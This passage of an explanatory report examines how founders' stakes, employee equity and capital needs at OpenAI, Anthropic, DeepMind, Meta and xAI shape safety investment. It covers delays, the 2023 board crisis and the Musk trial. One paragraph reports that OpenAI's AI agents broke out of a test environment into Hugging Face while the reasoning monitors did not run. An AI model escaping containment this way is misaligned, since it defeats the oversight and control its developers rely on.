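# Founders' stakes, funding pressure and new competitors: what they do to safety investment at frontier AI labs

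## Who owns the frontier labs and what safety investment means

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Five stand out in late 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk has merged into his rocket company, SpaceX. Several of their leaders say the systems they are building could one day cause disaster. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* quotes Anthropic's stock market prospectus, in which the company warned that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly.

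Precautions against such harm take money and time. The people who decide how much to spend on them may own a large part of the company or none of it, and some need outside money in amounts that few businesses have ever raised. The first question is whether a founder's stake and stated purpose, and the lab's need for capital, change how much the lab invests in safety. The second is whether competitors who enter for profit speed up AI development as a whole.

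How much a company spends on safety and how it affects the pace of the industry are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Even if Anthropic's founders spend more on precautions than their old employer would have, their company is still an entrant, meaning a competitor that joined after others had started, and its success puts pressure on the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI's top product executive, Fidji Simo, told staff to treat Anthropic's growth as a warning and pushed teams toward products for businesses, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). A careful lab can therefore speed up its rivals, while a careless lab that never gets near the frontier may endanger its own users without affecting other labs' schedules.

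### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means what a lab gives up to make its systems less likely to cause serious harm. A lab can use compute (processing time on specialised chips) for testing, monitoring and safety research instead of training its next product. It can assign staff to that work. It can delay a model that is ready to sell. It can also forgo revenue by not building a profitable product or by withholding it from most customers.

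Delay is the easiest of these to observe. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported his testimony and added that outsiders don't know when or why the committee made these requests. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 after tests showed how well it could find and exploit software flaws. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. As an example of forgone revenue, Anthropic says in its filing that it chose not to build image and video generators, to keep its compute for research and safety. Reuters saw the filing, and The Straits Times reported on it in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

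Ranking the labs by their total safety investment wouldn't mean much, because chip-hours, salaries, weeks of delay and lost sales have no common unit except money, and the price of a week depends on who else is in the market. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic held Mythos back "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". A two-month delay may do little harm to a leader, but a lab in third place might lose a generation of customers.

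Safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate. OpenAI gave up its video generator, Sora, in the spring of 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* attributed this to the company streamlining a sprawling range of products. Anthropic also gave up this kind of revenue, but only Anthropic listed it as a sacrifice for safety. Its reason may well be sincere, but "research" in its filing presumably includes research that makes Claude more capable. Much safety work also serves commercial ends. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less dangerous and easier to sell, and security that prevents a model from being stolen protects both the public and a trade secret.

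Spending on safety also doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI had built monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. In July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors "did not run" on the evaluations in question. They would still have been counted in a monitoring budget. A postponed release or a missing product is therefore better evidence for comparing labs than a claimed share of compute or staff, because outsiders can at least check that the release was late, even if they disagree about why.

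### Stakes, votes and legal forms

Equity is an ownership share in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Employees usually earn theirs by vesting, a schedule that releases shares over several years, and those who leave early forfeit the shares not yet released. A company's shares have no public market until it lists on a stock exchange, but labs sometimes arrange for investors to buy some of their employees' shares, which lets employees get cash well before a listing. The listing itself, an initial public offering (IPO), gives employees more opportunity to sell. On Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings.

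Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes, and a person can have it without a matching economic share. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A scholar of nonprofit accountability explains in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about the good and harm the company does. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, and no shareholder's return, when they decide on safety and security.

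| Lab | Leader's economic stake | Voting control | Legal form | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: no direct equity (Nov 2026) | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can replace all directors (Sept 2026) | Public benefit corporation since Oct 2025; unlisted (Nov 2026) | $122bn from investors (March 2026); revenue of about $50bn a year (Nov 2026) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: between 1% and 2%, worth over $20bn (Nov 2026) | Seven co-founders jointly: 50.1% of general votes; a separate trust elects four of seven directors (Nov 2026) | Public benefit corporation; listed Nov 2026 | $107bn from share sales (Nov 2026); revenue of $16.3bn (first half of 2026) |
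| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: not public (2026) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: just over half of Alphabet's votes (2025) | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company (2026) | Alphabet's advertising and cloud revenue (2026) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: about 13% (2025) | Zuckerberg: about three-fifths of votes (2025) | Ordinary listed company (2026) | Its own advertising revenue (2026) |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk: 46.4% (June 2026) | Musk: about 85% of votes (May 2026, before the listing) | Ordinary company; listed by June 2026 | Share sale (2026); launch and satellite business (2026) |

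The entries for Alphabet and Meta are rounded and come from the companies' 2025 proxy statements, so they are older than the rest. Founders control both companies through shares that carry ten votes each.

OpenAI has the most unusual ownership pattern. Altman, its chief executive, confirmed in an interview with Vanity Fair that he holds no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by the startup backer Y Combinator. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now calls going without equity a mistake because people trust him less for it. Most of his fortune is in other companies. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI with him and urged him to take shares, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

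Institutions hold the largest stakes in OpenAI. *Our structure* reports that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Those percentages have since shrunk. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of OpenAI's next funding round, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion and a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, that round alone reduced its stake from 26% to about 22%. The Foundation's control did not shrink, because its power to appoint directors comes from special rights rather than the number of shares it holds.

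That control has two qualifications. As of September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation is also a large investor, whose interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A nonprofit has no owners to enrich, but this one's charitable budget grows with OpenAI's share price. The same outlet put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The company has yet to go public, and *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety and alignment work as his reason.

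Anthropic's seven founders each held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express's summary of the amended prospectus. In the filing, 846.8 million shares are 5% of the fully diluted total (the count if every option and convertible note became a share). *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*, in The Free Press Journal, derived a total of about 16.9 billion shares from that figure, which gives each founder about 1.4% and the seven together about 10%. Each founder's portion is closer to 1.9% if only the shares outstanding after the listing are counted. The founders nonetheless cast 50.1% of the general vote, through a special share that carries no claim on profits. They have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity, though the pledge is not legally binding. The board majority answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose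 trustees have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's employees, not just its founders, have large financial stakes in the company. NPR cites an estimate of $232 billion for the combined equity of its 5,300 employees. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies. Its operations nearly broke even in the first half of 2026, with an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

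Some outside investors back more than one lab. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that after the listing Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, both in non-voting stock. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will therefore own part of a competitor to its own lab, DeepMind. Amazon has also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell computing capacity or chips to AI developers, so they gain when the industry grows, whichever lab is ahead.

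Musk has both a large stake in SpaceX and nearly complete control of it. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX* puts the next-largest shareholder's stake at 3.8%. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* describes him as nearly impossible to fire. If SpaceX is worth $1.5 trillion, the low end of what observers expected, his stake is worth about $700 billion, some thirty times an Anthropic founder's. But part of that value comes from rockets and satellites, so a setback in AI would take a smaller fraction of his wealth than of the Anthropic founders'. The same is true of Zuckerberg, who has his advertising business.

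### What the differences allow one to compare

Altman has almost no direct financial stake in OpenAI, while each Anthropic co-founder has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $20 billion. If personal stakes drive decisions about safety, a difference this large should be visible in what the two companies do.

Comparing the five companies won't by itself show how founders' stakes affect safety investment, because there are so few companies and they differ in several ways at once. Anthropic differs from SpaceX in the size of its leader's stake, but also in its legal form, its trust and the number of people who share control, so the effect of any one difference can't be isolated. Leaders without a stake may also have other motives. When Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he does the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true", and spoke of wanting to leave a mark. Comparisons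 within one company avoid some of this problem. Altman and Brockman lead the same firm, but only Brockman has a large stake in it. Anthropic kept the same seven founders when it gained a new set of shareholders in November 2026, although only a few weeks have passed since then.

People who study or run these companies hold five main views of what matters most:

- Founders and employees whose wealth sits in a lab's shares will lean toward speed, whatever they believe about the risks, because caution costs them personally.
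- Intentions at the top count for little in a company that must keep raising tens of billions of dollars, since whoever supplies the money ends up setting the terms.
- Safety survives commercial pressure only where founders who care about it hold enough votes to refuse their investors.
- Customers avoid unreliable products and courts punish harmful ones, so a lab that wants to make money already has good reason to be safe.
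- Rivalry sets the pace regardless of who owns what, because a lab that slows down alone gives up its place and leaves the danger where it was.

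## The view that personal wealth pushes founders and staff toward speed

A shareholder in a frontier lab gains when the lab grows and bears only a small part of the harm if one of its systems does serious damage. People who hold this view don't have to assume that founders are unusually greedy or that their public warnings are insincere. A founder can believe that a model may be dangerous, but each time she considers a release date, waiting costs her money while most of the benefit goes to strangers. If this changes even a few decisions a year, the lab will move faster than it would under people with no financial stake.

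### What a delay costs a shareholder

The figures in this illustration are invented, though the stake is about the size of an Anthropic co-founder's. Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of a lab worth $1.4 trillion, and postponing a model by two months would lower the lab's value by 2%. The delay costs her $400 million. Looking only at her own interests, she accepts it if

fall in the chance of disaster × her own loss from disaster > $400 million.

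If a disaster would wipe out her shares but leave her otherwise unharmed, she would lose $20 billion. Delaying then benefits her only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. A one-point reduction is worth $200 million to her, so she releases the model.

Suppose also that the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, including the shareholders' losses. The delay costs the shareholders $28 billion, so it is worthwhile for the world if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least about 0.28 percentage points. If the reduction is between 0.28 and 2 points, the founder turns down a delay that would be good for the world, because she bears 1.4% of the cost of waiting but would suffer only 0.2% of the damage. The range is probably wider, since some of the value a delayed lab loses goes to its competitors and isn't lost to the world.

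The founder's own loss is the weakest number here. A disaster that killed millions of people could kill her and her family too, and she might give up far more than $20 billion to prevent that. If she put her loss at $400 billion, a fall of 0.1 points would be enough. So the argument works best for harms that fall mainly on other people, such as a cyberattack on hospitals. For human extinction, it must also assume that people whose fortunes depend on a low estimate of the risk tend to arrive at one. That is plausible, but it is a claim about self-deception, which the arithmetic doesn't support.

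### Why concentration matters more than size

A founder with $20 billion can lose $400 million without noticing much change in her life. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. If all of the founder's wealth W is in the lab, a delay that costs her 2% of it lowers her satisfaction from ln W to ln(0.98W), a drop of about 0.02 whatever W is. An engineer whose entire savings are $2 million in shares loses the same amount of satisfaction, so in this model the founder's bigger stake doesn't give her a bigger temptation to avoid the delay.

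The result depends on the fraction of a person's wealth that is in the lab. If the fraction is a tenth, the loss from the same delay is about 0.002, a tenth as large. Whether a diversified owner is more careful also depends on what the disaster would destroy. The table shows how much a 2% delay would have to reduce the chance of disaster to be worthwhile to the holder, assuming the disaster wipes out 99% of either the lab's value or everything the holder owns.

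| Share of wealth in the lab | Disaster ruins only the lab | Disaster ruins all the holder's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| 10% | 1.92 points | 0.04 points |

When the risk is a society-wide disaster, a holder whose entire wealth is in the lab will wait only if waiting reduces the risk by ten times as much as a diversified holder would require. But she is more careful than the diversified holder about a scandal that would bankrupt the lab and hurt nobody else. Concentrated wealth therefore makes people more protective of the company and less willing to wait in order to protect everyone else.

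By this measure, ordinary employees may be under more pressure than founders. The staff equity that NPR reports at Anthropic averages about $44 million per employee, though the distribution is surely uneven. Vesting schedules and limits on sales keep much of that wealth in one company. The founders have far more, but they have pledged to give most of it away.

Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, who both help run OpenAI, differ widely in how much of their wealth is tied to the company. Ámbito's *¿Quién es el cofundador de OpenAI que debutó en la lista Forbes* (2026) gives Forbes' estimate of Brockman's fortune as $25.5 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI apart from $471 million in the payments company Stripe and a few small holdings. Forbes puts Altman's fortune at $3.3 billion, nearly all of it outside OpenAI. If having a fortune concentrated in the company pushes founders toward speed, Brockman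 should be pressing for speed while Altman holds back. Nothing public shows them dividing that way. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman said one of the few things they had disagreed about was whether Altman should take equity. This is weak evidence against the view, because outsiders hear little of their private disagreements.

### Employees and suppliers as superstakeholders

A board can in principle overrule a founder, but overruling the whole workforce is much harder. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, treats this difficulty as the central weakness of OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal structures.

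The chapter starts from a theory that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales developed for listed companies. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping some costly commitment, such as clean production. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and drop the commitment themselves. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. The protections they suggest all take power away from shareholders, for example through founder shares with extra votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

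OpenAI and Anthropic built protections of this kind, but the chapter argues that neither lab had much to fear from ordinary shareholders. Both had given equity to the groups they most depended on, their researchers and the technology companies that supply their compute. The chapter calls these groups superstakeholders, meaning employees or business partners whose stake in future profit is so large that they push the company to pursue it.

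Equity gives employees a reason to favor riskier bets. An employee on a plain salary usually prefers a stable employer, because a failed gamble can eliminate the job while a successful one brings no extra pay. An employee with shares also gains if the gamble succeeds, and an AI researcher whom any competitor would hire has little to fear from losing the job. Unlike ordinary investors, researchers can also cripple the lab by quitting. A compute supplier can do the same by cutting off the lab's access to servers.

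The chapter's first remedy keeps the equity but ties it to safety. Companies already use performance share units, which pay out more or fewer shares after about three years depending on results. A lab could make the payout depend on safety goals and the absence of accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would measure the results, because a board that had drifted from its safety goals could distort the measurement. One weakness discussed in the chapter is timing. A researcher whose shares vest in three years loses nothing if a danger appears in ten, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait. Cutting pay for each recorded accident would also give people a reason to record fewer of them.

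Another remedy is to raise money through unusual debt and pay staff in cash. The chapter discusses bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. The conversion would shrink everyone else's stake, which would discourage employees from pushing to abandon the mission. But according to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy these instruments. A less careful competitor could also keep offering ordinary shares and hire the staff away.

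The chapter's premise that start-ups have little to offer except equity is less true of the leading labs than it was. As a rough example, replacing $600,000 of yearly equity with cash for each of 1,000 researchers would cost $600 million, a little over 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026. A lab could spend less by replacing equity with cash only for the people who test models for danger and decide whether to release them. But anyone who moved into such a job would give up the equity gains their colleagues were making, so the best people might avoid it.

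### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. The directors had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to maximise profit, so they were formally free to act. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer and supplier of compute, assured them that it had jobs for them all. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats.

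The employees had a great deal of money at risk that week. They had been given few chances to sell their shares, and a sale was pending. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts, outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering revaluing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman's return the sale went through. It closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.)

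Employees may have had reasons besides money to sign. The board had explained very little, many employees admired Altman, and it is hard to refuse to sign a letter that nearly all of one's colleagues have signed. A breakdown of signatures by the size of each employee's holdings might help separate these motives, but nobody has published one. The chapter describes its account as speculation.

The dispute also wasn't clearly about safety. Former directors testified in 2026 that they had acted over Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). So the crisis doesn't show employees choosing money over a precaution, but it does show that employees with shares, backed by a supplier, can defeat a board that is legally free to ignore investors. A board that wants to impose an expensive delay now has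 to take that into account.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, also had a large stake in the company when he voted as a director to fire Altman. He testified that his shares were worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). The same fraction of OpenAI would have been worth roughly $650 million at the valuation in the pending sale. He had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, and he voted for the firing despite his stake. Within days, though, he had signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. His change of mind fits the wealth view, but a wish to keep the company from collapsing would explain it just as well.

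Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, thinks a similar coalition could form at Anthropic. He told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered this sort of worry on the day of the listing by saying that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and that the money it had raised only strengthened its resolve. The first costly delay after the listing will test that claim better than any advance statement from him could.

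### Equity as a reason to keep quiet

Equity can also affect safety by making it expensive to criticise the company, even if it doesn't make anyone want to go faster. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested.

Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then reported on company documents that had Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises of silence.

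Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left that spring and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In the logarithmic model, losing 85% of one's wealth hurts more than ninety times as much as losing 2%, so he accepted a far larger sacrifice than any founder makes by postponing a release. He ultimately kept the shares, but he didn't know he would when he refused.

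His case shows that a large, concentrated stake doesn't decide everyone's behaviour. It is weak evidence of how common such refusals are, because an employee who signed and stayed silent left no public trace. The threat also affected directors, regulators and journalists, who rely on insiders to learn when a lab has cut a test short. The insiders who know most have usually been there long enough to hold a lot of equity. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to use vested pay to punish people for raising concerns about risk.

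### What the Musk trial showed about motives

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the founders' private thoughts about money. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026.

Brockman's testimony gave Musk's lawyers their best material. He said he had put none of his own money into the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reports that he also conceded he never paid the $100,000 he had pledged to the nonprofit in 2015. The lawyers confronted him with a line from his 2017 journal, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026): "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

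How damning that line is depends partly on when Brockman wrote it. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it just days after he told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Ámbito dates it to August 2017. By OpenAI's account, the founders and Musk agreed that year that a for-profit structure was needed, and their negotiations over it didn't collapse until September. If the August date is right, Brockman was still negotiating his share of a new company, and a founder in that position might well ask what he hopes to earn from it.

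Musk's side also quoted a November 2017 note in which Brockman wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints a longer extract, in which the remark reads as a reason not to push Musk out. The extract also includes worries about raising enough money and about Musk starting a competitor inside Tesla. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that Brockman testified he had meant it would be hard to look at himself in the mirror, though the conversion would still have served the mission. Both sides chose extracts to support their case, and OpenAI's version also omits passages.

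A less famous passage in the same notes is more relevant to the superstakeholder argument. Brockman recorded Altman telling him and Sutskever that he cared most about the two of them being motivated and undistracted, and that they should work out a for-profit version if they weren't going to be happy in a nonprofit. OpenAI's post attributes their preference for a for-profit to the need for capital, which may be right. Even so, the wishes of two people the lab couldn't easily replace were already shaping its legal form six years before the board crisis.

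The trial also revealed that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, of his family office, the firm that manages his personal investments. The head of Musk's own family office warned at the time that Brockman would "have greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't put it quite like that. Such a tie matters because a company's president is one of the few people in a position to challenge its chief executive.

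The jury rejected Musk's claims in May after two hours of deliberation. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether the founders acted wrongly. The notes concern money and control, and they show that at least one founder thought about becoming very rich while OpenAI was choosing its legal form. None of the published passages shows anyone skipping a test or hurrying a release for personal gain.

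### Altman's lack of equity

Altman's case is the most obvious objection to the wealth view. He has no direct shares in OpenAI, yet under him the company set off the commercial race with ChatGPT and has stayed near the front of it. This only shows that equity isn't necessary for racing, since people can hurry for more than one reason, but it raises the question of what else might have motivated him.

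Altman's outside investments are one possible source of pressure toward speed. An exhibit at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, together worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Some of the others were too small to matter much, such as his $3.2 million of shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI.

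Altman's stake in Helion is the serious case. Business Today, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the company at a valuation of $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. If the $1.7 billion figure for his stake reflects the old valuation, the deal would have raised it to around $11 billion on paper, before dilution from new shares. Altman had recused himself from the formal decision. OpenAI declined to invest but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, and Helion has since cited that contract to prospective investors.

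OpenAI's directors had worried about this kind of conflict before they fired Altman in 2023, because they knew too little about his portfolio to tell how he might gain from the company's deals. The replacement board tightened its rules but has never published the details. Altman's investments explain OpenAI's choice of suppliers better than its release dates. They give him a reason to want AI companies to use a lot of electricity over the next decade, but delaying a model by two months would make almost no difference to a power contract that runs to 2035.

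The desire for power fits the record better than the desire for wealth. When Altman and the other founders negotiated with Musk in 2017, they argued about equity, but the talks broke down over control. Altman testified that Musk's demand for complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable", and that Musk had talked of passing that control on to his children. Someone who expects AI to reshape the world may care more about directing it than about owning 2% of the company that builds it, and a founder who falls behind leaves that role to somebody else. This fits what Altman told Vanity Fair about power and leaving a mark, which is also easier for whoever builds the technology first. Paying everyone at a lab in cash would not remove the desire for power or the desire to leave a mark.

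Altman also told the magazine that if putting the mission first makes OpenAI's share price drop, "then it falls", as Dina reports. He holds no shares, so he can say that more easily than his employees can. Since November 2023 he has owed his job partly to employees with much of their wealth in OpenAI, and he may hurry for their sake even if he gains nothing himself. This is probably the best reply to his case in support of the wealth view. It is also hard to test, because the other labs pay their staff in equity too. Anthropic restricted Mythos even though its founders and employees had fortunes in its shares.

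## The view that the need for capital overrides founders' intentions

Whether or not Altman owns shares, OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars from other people, and so does any lab without another business to fund it. People who hold this view think that need explains more about safety than anything a founder wants or owns. Training costs more than donors or a rich founder could cover, so a lab stays at the frontier only while investors, lenders and chip suppliers keep paying for it. They pay because they expect revenue, so a founder who won't put revenue first will soon lose her place to someone who will.

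The view applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to every lab. Muppidi and Huang point out in *Future in motion* that these younger companies have to rely on others for computing power. Google and Meta, however, can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, and Google could run DeepMind at a loss for years if its controlling shareholders wanted to.

### From a chip contract to a release date

A lab has to order computing capacity long before it knows what customers will pay for it. Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, but may not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said Anthropic planned around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations if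 demand fell short.

A lab that is cautious in this way loses customers. By late 2025 Anthropic was running out of computing power, and Muppidi and Huang report that it had to limit free use and raise some prices. It then signed dozens of contracts in a few months. *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that it also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

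Once a lab has signed a contract, it needs revenue to pay for it. Anthropic's contract with Google sets a minimum level of use, and Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less. Some of its funding gets more expensive when sales fall short. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can issue the chipmaker Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then take shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. The published accounts mention no exception for sales lost to a safety delay.

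Revenue depends on having a model that customers prefer. Most large customers pay for what they use, so a lab with a weaker model can lose sales within weeks. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. One commentator, in the newsletter thezvi, links the slowdown to a stretch when customers were unhappy with several Claude models and impressed by OpenAI's, though the summer season and the shortage of computing power may also have contributed.

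The last step is the effect of a late release on the next round of funding. If growth slows, investors put a lower value on the lab, and it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. It can then afford less computing power, which makes its next model weaker. This is the least certain part of the mechanism. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos didn't stop the company from holding the largest share sale on record seven months later, so investors don't punish every delay, at least when the lab is ahead.

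### How OpenAI changed its legal form

People who hold this view usually cite OpenAI, which changed its legal form as it needed more money. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's later account it received only about $130 million in donations. Donors get no financial return, so few will give billions.

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a subsidiary in which investors and employees could earn a limited profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. It wanted more than a share of the profits, and OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its only cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology.

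Later investors wanted the limit removed. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and the press reported that investors could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI said that people investing on this scale needed conventional shares. When the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, it said it could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

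The original plan would also have moved control from the nonprofit to the company. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and scholars, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. The public benefit corporation created in October has ordinary shares with no profit limit.

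The investors got the financial terms they asked for, while public officials preserved the nonprofit's formal control. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view, that whoever supplies the money decides everything. How strong the evidence is depends on whether the nonprofit's directors would ever use their power against the company's funders, and the board that tried in 2023 gave way within five days.

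### Why a profit cap may change little

A cap of 100 times the original investment is very high. An investor who put in $10 million and now has a stake worth $300 million still gains from every further rise in the company's value, as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap affects her only as her stake approaches $1 billion, and by then the company may have made most of the decisions the cap was meant to influence.

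In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss argues that even a low profit cap may fail, mainly because the largest investors in AI start-ups often aren't seeking a return on their shares. Big technology companies invest to get early access to new models, to recruit talent or to create demand for their own products. Others do want money but can earn it through their business dealings with the lab. Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services. Anthropic has never had a profit cap, but a cap on Amazon's shares wouldn't have limited Amazon's cloud sales. Similarly, OpenAI promised in its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

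Weiss also argues that a cap can make investors less willing to pay for safety. In an invented example, a release today would bring an investor $100 million, while another six months of testing would lead to either $300 million or $40 million with equal chances. Without a cap, the investor prefers to wait, since waiting is worth $170 million on average. If the investor's return is capped at $100 million, waiting is worth only $70 million on average, so the investor prefers to release now.

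In this example, the cap pushes her toward haste because waiting is the riskier choice financially. If the hasty release instead had equal chances of bringing $300 million and nothing, and the careful one brought a sure $100 million, the cap would push her toward care. A cap makes investors dislike financial risk, so whether it helps safety depends on which choice is riskier for the company. For a lab that fears a ruinous accident, caution may well be the safer choice financially too.

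Weiss's account of informal power matters more for the capital view. Like the superstakeholder argument, it concerns the people whose money, chips or knowledge a lab can't do without. Directors with no financial interest may still give in to them, and accept investors' terms for the sake of the mission, if they believe the lab would otherwise collapse and leave the field to less careful people.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

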